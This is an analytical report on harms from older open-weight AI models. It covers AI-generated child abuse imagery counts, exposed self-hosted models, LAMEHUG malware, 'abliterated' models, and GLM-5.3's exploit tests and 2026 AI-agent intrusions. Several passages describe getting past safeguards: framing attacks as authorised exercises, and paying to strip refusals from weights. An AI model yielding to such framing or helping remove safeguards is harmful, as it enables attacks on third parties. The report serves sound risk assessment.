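| Cost of a copy | Several hundred dollars | Storage and a download | Too low |
| Manufacture | A factory builds each one | The developer trains it once | Too low |
| Transport and seizure | Police can intercept and confiscate it | It crosses borders unseen, and other copies remain | Too low |
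| Supplies | Cheap ammunition | Inference compute | Too high for large models, too low for small ones |
| Wear | Slow | None, though its knowledge dates | Slightly too low |
| Skill | Little | Some to set up, but it supplies other skills | Too high or too low, depending on the user |
| Traceability | Serial numbers and marks on bullets | Few reliable marks on its output | Too low |
| Recall | Governments can collect and destroy some | Practically impossible | Slightly too low |
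| Effect as defences change | Constant on an unprotected body | Patches stop each exploit, but it can look for new flaws | Too high where owners install fixes |
| Improvement after release | Minor | Cheap and sometimes large | Too low |
| Defender's access to the same tool | Little protection | Can find and fix flaws | Too high where defenders use it |

Most of the rows are marked "too low", but counting them would be misleading because the two features that favour defenders, patching and access to the same tool, can outweigh the rest in a well-run company. Those two features do almost nothing for the victim of a fake intimate image. The weapons comparison may therefore make the harm from computer intrusion look too high or too low, depending on the target, but it almost certainly makes the harm from image abuse look too low.

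### What does carry over

Low price matters for software much as it does for rifles. The operators of the four botnets in the March 2026 case sold access to other criminals, according to the U.S. Justice Department, so customers did not need to build their own. Defending against such attacks is expensive. Robert Coelho, who has worked for years with companies that protect gaming servers, told KrebsOnSecurity that coping with attacks of Aisuru's size takes at least a million dollars a month in network capacity. Roadside bombs also cost far less than the effort to stop them.

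Ease of use carries over too. Antonakakis and colleagues attribute much of the Mirai botnet's success to its simplicity, which let it infect many kinds of device, and conclude that novice techniques were enough to threaten some of the best-defended websites in the world. For the same reason, a small model that anyone can install with a few clicks may cause more trouble than a stronger one that needs a rack of servers.

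Soldiers valued the Kalashnikov because it rarely failed, and attackers also want reliable software. NSA staff reportedly nicknamed an early version of EternalBlue "EternalBluescreen" because it kept crashing the computers it attacked, which risked alerting their owners. Kimi K3 completed AISI's long network attack once in ten attempts. That success rate might be enough for a gang that attacks hundreds of small firms and doesn't care which ones it gets into. It would be little use to someone who needs to enter a particular network unnoticed, because each failed attempt could alert the defenders.

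Attackers also need an organisation to turn a break-in into money or lasting damage. WannaCry disrupted organisations in over 150 countries but collected only about $140,000 in ransom, partly because the attackers had no reliable way to tell which victims had paid. According to the introduction to Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, past operations often look messier and less successful than news coverage suggests. The operators of the Aisuru botnet seem to have been better organised. Unnamed sources told XLab, a Chinese security company, that one person developed the botnet, another looked for new flaws and a third handled sales.

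An older model could do much of the developer's work and perhaps some of the search for flaws. It would help less with finding customers, laundering the proceeds or deciding whom to trust. A criminal group that already does those things well therefore stands to gain more from a free model than a newcomer does. Horowitz found something similar for armies and insurgents.

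## What harm have older open-weight models already done?

The best-documented harm from open-weight models is child sexual abuse imagery, which offenders have made with freely downloadable image generators since at least 2023. There is much less evidence of other misuse. Ukrainian investigators have found malware that relied on an open-weight model, and at least one extremist has claimed to use an "uncensored" AI, but it is unclear how much damage followed in either case. Models without safeguards are easy to find, though that alone doesn't show that anyone has used them to hurt people.

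### Child sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works with companies and police to remove it. In October 2023 it reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged that 2,562 were illegal and realistic enough for British law to treat them like photographs. Later counts cover whole years and many websites, so they are not directly comparable with this one.

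Internet Watch Foundation analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14 per cent more than in 2024, according to the foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The material also shifted from still images towards video. The foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a two-year total of 15,036, including 13 videos from 2024 and 3,443 from 2025. Subtracting the videos from each year's total shows that the number of still images fell by about a third.

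Analysts then found more still images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026). Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the figures as 6,310 and 4,512, though the second is slightly lower than the number that subtraction gives. The monthly rate in early 2026 was nearly three times that of 2025, a low year for still images, and about 80 per cent higher than that of 2024.

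| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | About 4,600 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | Not included in the count |

These numbers depend on where analysts look and what the public reports to them. The foundation confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery in 2025, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026). Of these, 491, or fewer than one in 600, contained realistic AI-generated material. The true amount of AI-generated material is certainly larger, because offenders can make images on their own computers and exchange them through encrypted networks that analysts cannot see.

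#### Which models offenders use

Open models "remain the tool of choice" for offenders who generate child sexual abuse images, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026). Members of some dark-web forums advise one another against generating these images on cloud services, where a company might trace the user, and some forums ban people who try. The lack of oversight gives these offenders a reason to choose an open model even when a closed one makes better pictures.

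Offenders also adapt open models to depict particular people. In December 2025 one forum offered 202 such adaptations, some trained on images of identified abuse victims. One victim, whom the Internet Watch Foundation calls Olivia, suffered abuse between the ages of three and eight and is now in her twenties. Offenders have trained models on the old images of her and shared those models for free. In a case like hers, the model's existence is a harm in addition to the pictures made with it.

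Some of the underlying models are several years old. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, the best-known open image generator, in August 2022. In May 2024 American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using it to make thousands of sexual images of young children. But the Internet Watch Foundation says some offenders use the latest models, powerful hardware and methods that can take months to master. It does not separate the output of old models from that of new ones in its annual counts.

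The rise in AI-generated abuse videos is the best evidence that the release of open models matters. OpenAI demonstrated its closed video generator, Sora, in February 2024, and several companies sold access to similar tools that year, yet analysts found only 13 such videos. In 2025, developers released several open video models, offenders adopted them immediately, and the count rose to 3,443. The jump therefore came when open models became capable enough, some months after closed ones had. This timing fits a threshold harm, although the Internet Watch Foundation says only that the new models may have contributed. The models were new when offenders adopted them, and were "older" only in that they trailed the closed frontier.

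Closed models have also produced such images when their safeguards were weak. In January 2026 the social network X restricted its chatbot Grok after reports that users were telling it to sexualise pictures of women and children. A service built into a popular app can reach people who would never install an image generator at home. Because Grok runs on company servers, X could at least change it for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, though only after the harm had begun.

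Children in Britain are reporting more suspected fake sexual images of themselves, but their reports don't identify the tools used. Under-18s can ask the Internet Watch Foundation to remove sexual images of them, and since 2025 they have been able to say if they think an image is fake. They did so in 397 reports in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026, according to the foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Some of those images may come from ordinary photo editing, and others from commercial "nudify" apps, whose users may not know which model the app runs.

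### A scan of self-hosted models

Most evidence about text models describes what happens before any harm has occurred. The largest such study is *Silent Brothers*, by Censys, which maps devices connected to the internet, and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. Researchers scanned for computers running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models on one's own machine. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet.

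Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 such computers in 130 countries, though far fewer were reachable at any one time. More than a third appeared in the data only once, while about 23,000 accounted for three-quarters of all observations. The most common model families were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2. Alibaba and Google released the original Qwen2 and Gemma 2 in June 2024, but the family labels can also cover later models with the same design. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, which is small enough to run on a home computer. People who host their own models evidently use older and smaller ones than GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

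Ollama often reveals a model's *system prompt*, the standing instructions that its owner has given it. The researchers could read these for roughly a quarter of the models they observed, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. They judged that 7.5 per cent of the visible prompts could enable harmful activity, including hacking, harassment, fraud, theft of personal data and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. That amounts to

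0.25 × 0.075 ≈ 0.019,

or just under 2 per cent of all the models observed. The other three-quarters could contain a much higher or lower share of harmful prompts.

SentinelLABS also found 201 computers, about one in 870, on which someone had explicitly removed the safeguards with standard "uncensored" instructions. This is a minimum, because the researchers could not see every prompt, and someone who has altered the weights does not need an uncensored prompt.

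The scan could not show what anyone asked a model to do, or identify victims. A fraudster might instruct a model to answer every question, but so might a novelist or a company testing its own defences. A criminal can also get plenty of use from a model instructed only to be a helpful assistant. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who leads research at SentinelOne, told Reuters that some of the use was "obviously criminal", but the percentages describe how owners had set up their machines and cannot be used to count crimes.

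The sample is also limited to Ollama users who exposed their computers to strangers, many of them probably by accident. It misses anyone who used different software or kept Ollama's default setting, as a careful criminal would. The 2 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how many private users of open-weight models have bad intentions.

The scan does show that strangers can use models running on other people's machines. An attacker who finds an exposed machine can use it to write spam or phishing emails while its owner pays for the electricity. SentinelLABS found about 5,000 capable machines that were online 87 per cent of the time on average. Nearly half of all the machines in the scan ran models set up to use tools, such as programs that execute code. Access to these machines makes the cost of hardware less of an obstacle for attackers, at least for small models. But the researchers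 did not measure how many attackers had used the machines this way.

### Malware that calls a model

On 10 July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, received reports of emails from someone posing as a ministry official. The sender used hijacked accounts to write to government bodies, according to The Hacker News (2025), and attached malware that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. One version was disguised as an uncensored AI image generator. A week later CERT-UA published a notice, *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), attributing the operation with medium confidence to APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian state.

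Once the LAMEHUG malware was running on a victim's computer, it requested some of its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model that Alibaba had released eight months earlier. The model returned one-line Windows commands for gathering information about the computer and collecting documents from certain folders. LAMEHUG ran them and sent the files to the attackers, according to MITRE, an American nonprofit that catalogues hacking techniques.

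This was a real attack by a capable attacker using a model well behind the closed frontier of mid-2025, but the model seems to have contributed little. Any competent programmer could have written those commands in advance, and APT28 had been breaking into government networks for years without a language model. Fetching the commands from a model may have made the malware harder for antivirus software to recognise, since the file did not contain the suspicious instructions. It is unknown whether that helped APT28 steal anything it would otherwise have missed.

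LAMEHUG also did not use the main advantage of open weights, which is that an attacker can run a private copy of the model. It sent its requests through Hugging Face's online service, so the company could in principle have logged or blocked them. A 32-billion-parameter model is too large for it to be practical for malware to bring a copy onto an ordinary office computer. An attacker who wanted more secrecy could have run the model on a rented server, but would have had to pay for the server, and investigators might have found it.

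PromptLock, which caused more alarm the following month, was an NYU research prototype, not an attack. The security company ESET found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking, and announced the first AI-powered ransomware. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* reported that the program used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to write scripts as it ran. ESET learned that it was a prototype two days after the announcement, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*.

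Researchers at New York University built PromptLock to demonstrate that a language model could run a complete ransomware attack. They uploaded it to VirusTotal during routine testing without clearly labelling it as academic work, and it did not function outside the laboratory, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. PromptLock shows what an open-weight model could do in an experiment, but it was not a second attack alongside LAMEHUG, because it had no attacker and no victim.

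### Extremists and fraudsters

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how extremists use technology, had recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which someone used AI as a practical assistant. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The deaths do not show that the attackers needed AI. The totals also do not separate open-weight models from closed ones, so they cannot show how much of the problem comes from open-weight models.

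Some of the known cases involved closed models. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said that a soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel had used ChatGPT to help plan the explosion. The evidence for open-weight models is weaker. According to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story on WXXI News that relies on the nonprofit Counter Extremism Project, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. The person was anonymous and may have been boasting. We can't tell from the claim which model they used, whether its answers were any good, or whether a real plot existed.

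The evidence on fraud is similar. On a cybercrime forum, one user asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended a tool that removes safeguards from open-weight models. The exchange shows interest in fraud, and perhaps an attempt, but nobody has connected it to a victim. Fraud with open-weight models may still be common, since scam messages are hard to trace to a model.

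Court cases will understate recent misuse of both kinds of model, because arrests and trials often come months or years after the misuse. A model that criminals began using this summer would barely appear in court cases yet.

### Unrestricted variants on Hugging Face

Users often upload altered versions of open-weight models that no longer refuse requests, and many label them "abliterated". Hugging Face listed about 600 of these in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026, according to WXXI News. Later in 2026, a search for the word returned more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. These counts leave out unrestricted models made with other methods or given other names.

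Uploads of models with their refusals removed have grown partly because new tools automate the work. Removing refusals used to take expertise, but now one enthusiast can process many models and post each in several sizes. A tenfold increase in uploads therefore need not mean that ten times as many people are involved, let alone ten times as many criminals.

Additional uploads may also make little difference to access. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model already has an abliterated version. If he is right, anyone who wants an unrestricted model can already get one, and further uploads are mostly duplicates. The first unrestricted copy of a much more capable model would matter far more, even though it would also count as only one upload.

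The number of uploads is poor evidence of how much harm these models have done, because many are never downloaded and people want the others for many different reasons. WXXI News mentions users who generate pornography, security researchers, and police who might simulate a terrorist attack.

### Why incident counts cannot settle the comparison

The most serious documented cases of AI-assisted hacking by human attackers in 2025 involved Claude, a closed model. In August Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in that espionage campaign, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Claude's role was much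 larger than that of the model used in LAMEHUG, which wrote one-line commands.

The espionage campaign became known because Anthropic could see it. If the same group had run a downloaded model on its own servers, the victims might have noticed the break-ins, but probably nobody would have known that a model was involved. The campaign is therefore weak evidence that serious attackers prefer the best model available, even at the risk of detection. Such a preference would fit the distinction between contested and threshold harm, since a spy needs a strong model while someone who makes abuse images can put privacy first.

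CBS News makes the same point about a later case, in which Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Nobody has a comparable record for downloaded models, so their misuse is discovered mainly when it leaves traces elsewhere, such as abuse images that circulate among strangers or the instructions in LAMEHUG's code for contacting a named model. A hacker who uses a privately run model to write an ordinary program leaves neither kind of trace.

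Suppose that *H* is the true number of serious misuses and *v* is the share that someone detects, traces to a model and makes public. The number on record is then

R = vH.

In an invented example, there are 40 recorded cases of misuse for closed models and five for open-weight ones. If 20 per cent of closed-model misuse becomes public, the true number of cases is 200. If 5 per cent of open-weight misuse becomes public, the true number is 100, and closed models are the bigger problem. If only 1 per cent does, the true number is 500, and open-weight models are the bigger problem. Nobody has a reliable estimate of *v*, the share of misuse that becomes public, for either kind of model.

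The record of closed-model misuse is also incomplete. Companies choose which cases to publish, they miss users who disguise their purpose well, and some publish much less than others. Companies that sell closed models benefit when readers conclude that oversight works. If a provider improves its monitoring, misuse may appear to be getting worse because the provider detects more of it.

The shortage of recorded attacks with open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare, and no evidence that they are common. Someone who assumes that every missing case is a hidden one could justify any number. The record on abuse imagery is more informative because analysts start with the harm and work back to the tool. They can sometimes find the name of the model and its adaptations in the metadata stored with an image.

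Police could extend this approach by recording which models they find on seized computers, along with the models' release dates, and publishing the totals. The totals would show how much misuse involves models a generation behind the frontier, which almost no current counts do. This method would work better for images than for fraud or hacking, because an intruder's computer is often in another country and a scam email gives police little reason to look for a model.

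## How much do older open-weight models add to cyberattacks?

The release of GLM-5.3 is close to a natural test of this question. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, because of the model's hacking ability, gave it only to selected defenders. Three weeks later, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) forecast that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would probably increase within months. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that nearly matched Mythos Preview on some of the same tests. If such models add a great deal to cyberattacks, the effect should have begun to show in the autumn.

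Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks. Axios reports that the company had trained the model specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. During the delay, Z.ai gave access only to chosen security partners. The model has 320 billion weights, less than half as many as GLM-5.2, and the same permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of hacking.

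### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

In September, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, the Chrome benchmark, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent). A gap that small could easily be chance. Kimi K3 produced no complete exploits when AISI and CAISI tested it in July.

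Anthropic's second benchmark, which is private, tests whether a model can take full control of how a program runs. GLM-5.3 did so on 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives Mythos Preview's rate as 6 per cent, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero. With only four successes, GLM-5.3's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent. The result is good evidence that GLM-5.3 can do something earlier open-weight models could not, but weak evidence of how it ranks against Mythos Preview.

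Both benchmarks cover a narrow skill. David Brumley of Bugcrowd, the security company that launched ExploitBench with Carnegie Mellon researchers, warned against extrapolating from that benchmark. He told Infosecurity Magazine that Chrome is unusually well audited and that a model might do better or worse against an ordinary web application (*Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits*).

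Anthropic competes with Z.ai and would benefit if governments came to see open-weight models as dangerous. But it gains little from telling customers that a cheap rival nearly matches its most famous hacking model. CAISI, which sells no products, reached a similar view on 17 September, when it estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the American frontier.

At the launch, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai argues that defenders need hacking ability too, which it calls an "open shield", and says that its GLM models have already found more than 2,400 flaws. It also conceded that it would have no control over what people did with the weights.

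GLM-5.3 is further behind on longer attacks. It completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. The two sets of scenarios were not identical, but that alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

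Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that researchers examined, the model drew on code it remembered from training, Help Net Security reports. Sometimes the remembered code provided an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already made. Scores on well-known open-source programs may therefore overstate how well a model would do on unfamiliar software. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the problem probably distorts models' scores more than their ranking.

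Memory cannot be the whole explanation. In one of Anthropic's sessions, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. The model worked for a day and needed less than an hour of an expert researcher's attention. But the expert may have guided the model better in that time than a novice could in a week.

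### What a private copy costs

In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 refused an openly malicious request, but two simple methods often got past its safeguards. Describing the job as an authorised security exercise worked in 64 per cent of cases, and a second method worked in 92 per cent. A copy from which Anthropic had removed the refusals cooperated every time. Kumari reports that other developers published modified copies within days of the launch, and that the same methods did not have the same effect on Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models.

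Anthropic used 2,200 hours of chip time, worth about $4,400, to remove the refusals from the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. Only one person has to pay for this, because others can then download the modified model.

Tom's Hardware argues that the cost of running the full model may be the biggest obstacle for attackers. A machine with eight H200 chips rents for about $30 an hour. The outlet calculates that 100 million tokens, at 100 tokens a second, would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422.

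That figure is far too high for hacking, because it assumes that the model writes every token. In a test described in Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, GLM-5.3 used 93.1 million tokens of input and wrote only 366,000. (Hacktron is a security company that uses AI to find flaws.) At 100 tokens a second, the writing takes about an hour, and a server can read text much faster than it can write it. The whole run lasted just over 20 hours, so the rented machine would have cost roughly

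20.2 × $30 ≈ $600.

That would deter a bored teenager but not a ransomware gang. The same run would have cost $26 on Z.ai's own service, but Z.ai could have monitored it.

### Turning Firefox's repairs into attacks

Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the patch gap, the time between the publication of a security fix and its release to users. Mozilla publishes changes to the code of its Firefox browser before it ships them, so an attacker can study a fix and work out what was broken. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an attempt to imitate an unsophisticated hacker who had only the information available on the day of each release.

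GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. For each, it built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. Computing cost about $1,000 per version. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per attack, and the fastest took 12. Since Firefox now ships an update every week, an attacker who needs two days still has about five days to use the attack, plus however long each user takes to install the next version.

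The $1,000 leaves out the preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including the work of building a realistic offline copy of the target and its early trials. If an attacker had to spend $100,000 on preparation and could then attack *n* releases, the average cost of each would be

$1,000 + $100,000 / *n*.

That is about $17,700 each for six releases, or $2,900 each for a year of weekly ones. A real attacker might need less preparation, since some of Epoch's money went on research. But the set-up might also stop working. All the attacks on the most recent versions relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the next attack should be harder.

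The same approach failed on Chrome after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues are not much reassured by this, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. In another of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash attacked a system through a known Chrome flaw for $20.40, but a researcher had picked out two known flaws and supplied public information about them. Epoch's model had to find a way in by itself. Much of the difficulty evidently lies in choosing which flaws to pursue, and a skilled person still helps a great deal with that choice.

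Closed models had done this kind of work earlier in the year. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. GLM-5.3's six out of six doesn't show that it is more capable, because a release contains many fixes and the attacker needs only one that works. Mythos Preview's exploits also ran the attacker's own code, which gives an attacker more control than reading files. Still, Anthropic thought this capability too dangerous to sell in April, and less than five months later anyone could download a model that had it, at least against one browser.

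Epoch used GLM-5.3 through commercial hosting services, including Z.ai's, and none of them refused or intervened. The researchers described their work as a security exercise, but it otherwise looked like a real attack. These services don't seem to have been supervising their customers, although hosting services are able to.

### What an exploit does not do by itself

A working exploit is one step in an attack. Anthropic lists others that take time and money: finding suitable targets, delivering the exploit to them and avoiding detection. In the Firefox attack, someone would have to set up the web page and get the right people to visit it. The attacker would then have to turn the stolen files into money without going to prison. Hacktron thinks this difficulty is a large part of why far fewer companies suffer break-ins than could.

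Writing the exploit used to be the scarcest step, because it needed rare expertise, so a model that makes it cheap could matter more than its place in a list suggests. How much depends on who is using it. Suppose that an attack has four steps, of which the exploit is one. A professional gang has a 50 per cent chance at each, and a novice has a 1 per cent chance of writing the exploit and 10 per cent at each of the rest. A model then raises the chance at the exploit step to 90 per cent for both. (All these numbers are invented.)

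| Attacker | Success without the model | Success with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Professional gang | 0.5 × 0.5³ = 6.3% | 0.9 × 0.5³ = 11.3% |
| Novice | 0.01 × 0.1³ = 0.001% | 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.09% |

With the model's help, the novice is 90 times as likely to succeed but still fails more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The gang's chances less than double, but they rise by far more percentage points than the novice's. The figures in the table would be different if the model also helped with the other three steps, as an agent that runs a whole attack would.

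An exploit that works on one machine may fail on another. Hacktron tested this with PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP, which runs roughly 70 per cent of websites whose server software outsiders can identify. Hacktron gave five models the same working exploit and asked each to adapt it to a different, realistic website on an isolated network.

| Model | Result | Time | Cost |
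|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (closed) | Succeeded | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | Succeeded | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 | Failed | Over 20 h | $26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Failed | Over 20 h | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Failed | Over 18 h | $120 |

GLM-5.3 came closest of the three open models, getting the exploit to work on a local copy but not over the network. Hacktron reports a similar pattern in its own work, where open models are cheap and good at common website flaws but "weren't useful" on the hardest ones.

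One company ran this test on one target, apparently only once per model, so it can't show how often GLM-5.3 would fail. But the result fits the others. GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview at writing an exploit for a known flaw, and falls further behind when it has to deal with an unfamiliar system that it cannot see.

### The flaws that came to light in October

Between 16 and 23 October, researchers and companies disclosed so many serious flaws that people in the industry began to talk of "Black October". Defenders had found most of these flaws, so the disclosures alone are little evidence about attacks. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* reports that Google's threat researchers found that the monthly number of newly disclosed flaws had doubled during 2026 because of AI. Microsoft issued its largest update ever, with fixes for more than 1,400 flaws. A company that finds and fixes more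 flaws has more to disclose, but its customers are safer once they install the fixes.

The PHP flaws caused the most alarm, and the AI models used to find them were closed or private. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that the security firm Calif found the flaws with OpenAI's models, and that Google's security company Wiz found them independently with in-house models. Human experts also contributed, and AI added a way to exploit an existing weakness. PHP's maintainers had known about that weakness for two years without seeing it as a cause for concern, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*.

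Technical details leaked before the fix was ready. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the official announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. Its chief executive said in Hindustan Times' *The internet is under attack, and we have very few answers* that the count soon reached the millions. An attempt takes almost no effort, and most of these will have failed. The British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, so the flaw caused disruption that didn't depend on a successful break-in.

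On 24 October the PHP Foundation said it knew of no successful attack. Two days later the security company Dream Research reported that someone had used the flaws, together with an older one in Linux, to take control of 24 corporate firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The firewalls' maker, Palo Alto Networks, has confirmed attacks on such systems. Dream found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's machines but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* describes what had happened with each of the month's main flaws by early November.

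| Flaw | Fixed or contained | Attacks known by early November |
|---|---|---|
| PHP | 21 October | 24 firewalls taken over, and many failed attempts |
| Brotli (software that unpacks web data) | 21 October | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists it as exploited, with few public details |
| Plex Media Server | Early August | Intruders installed cryptocurrency miners and other malware |
| GitLab (a site for managing code), earlier flaw | 12 October | Attempts, including some against the Alpine Linux project |
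| GitLab, flaw of the highest severity | 21 October | None reported |
| Certificate keys at the Indian company eMudhra | 17 October | No malicious use confirmed |

Plex had fixed its flaws in early August, more than two months before CISA listed them as under attack. The victims had presumably not installed the available update, the same failure that made EternalBlue so destructive. The flaw with the highest severity rating had led to no reported attacks. Alarming disclosures are therefore a poor guide to where the damage will be.

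The PHP flaws are still dangerous because 73 per cent of PHP installations were running versions that no longer received support, Tom's Hardware reports. Hacktron suggests that the open models' failure in its test helped to limit mass break-ins. If so, that protection will last only until an open-weight model can adapt the exploit, and many of the affected websites may still be unpatched by then.

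### Attacks that used AI, and the models behind them

In the clearest case of AI doing most of an attacker's work, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites, starting on 25 September, and broke into those of over 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, relies on Snorre Fagerland, a researcher who watched the campaign through the hacker's badly secured software. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. The agents seemed to use both DeepSeek's open-weight models and Anthropic's Claude Code, which runs on closed models.

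Fagerland estimated that the campaign cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in. A typical success took around 23 hours, so the 100 successes alone represent some 2,300 hours of work. One person working 40 hours a week would need more than a year to do that, while the campaign took about three weeks. It broke into about one site in 12, which is enough for an attacker who doesn't need to reach a particular target.

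The resulting harm is less clear. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Deere said it had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the hacked site held only product support pages. Fagerland found about two dozen cases of criminals using the same open-source agent software, Cairn. One of the criminals stole many credit card details.

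The most damaging campaigns used ARTEX, an open-source program that can work with any AI model and directs AI agents through a break-in from start to finish. Microsoft attributes an October attack on ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers, to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (The Vanguard USA) reports that the group tried to sign in to the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 organisations, at up to 2,900 attempts a minute. Most attempts failed, but in several cases the group gained high-level access within three hours. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) lists victims in government, defence, finance and energy.

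Other groups soon adopted the program. A criminal gang began using it against financial companies in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). By 25 November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) had named six groups using it, including Salt Typhoon, known for spying on American telephone companies. Microsoft says the program sped up work these groups already did, such as scanning networks and attacking passwords. Guessing passwords thousands of times a minute does not require a frontier model, or even a very capable one.

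The worst reported losses came in November. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using ARTEX* reports that unidentified attackers stole data from the CIA and two other American intelligence agencies, apparently using ARTEX among other tools. An attack with ARTEX also led the European Commission to shut down two staff applications. By then, ARTEX's developer had closed the project, but thousands of copies remained online.

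| Case | AI involved | Open-weight or closed? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Asian organisations, July | DeepSeek's models | Open-weight, but perhaps through DeepSeek's own service |
| Breach at Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's models | Closed |
| Over 100 companies, September and October | Apparently DeepSeek and Claude Code | Both |
| ConnectWise and other organisations, from September | ARTEX | Model not named |
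| 24 firewalls, October | Signs of AI tools | Unknown |
| American intelligence agencies, by November | Apparently ARTEX | Model not named |

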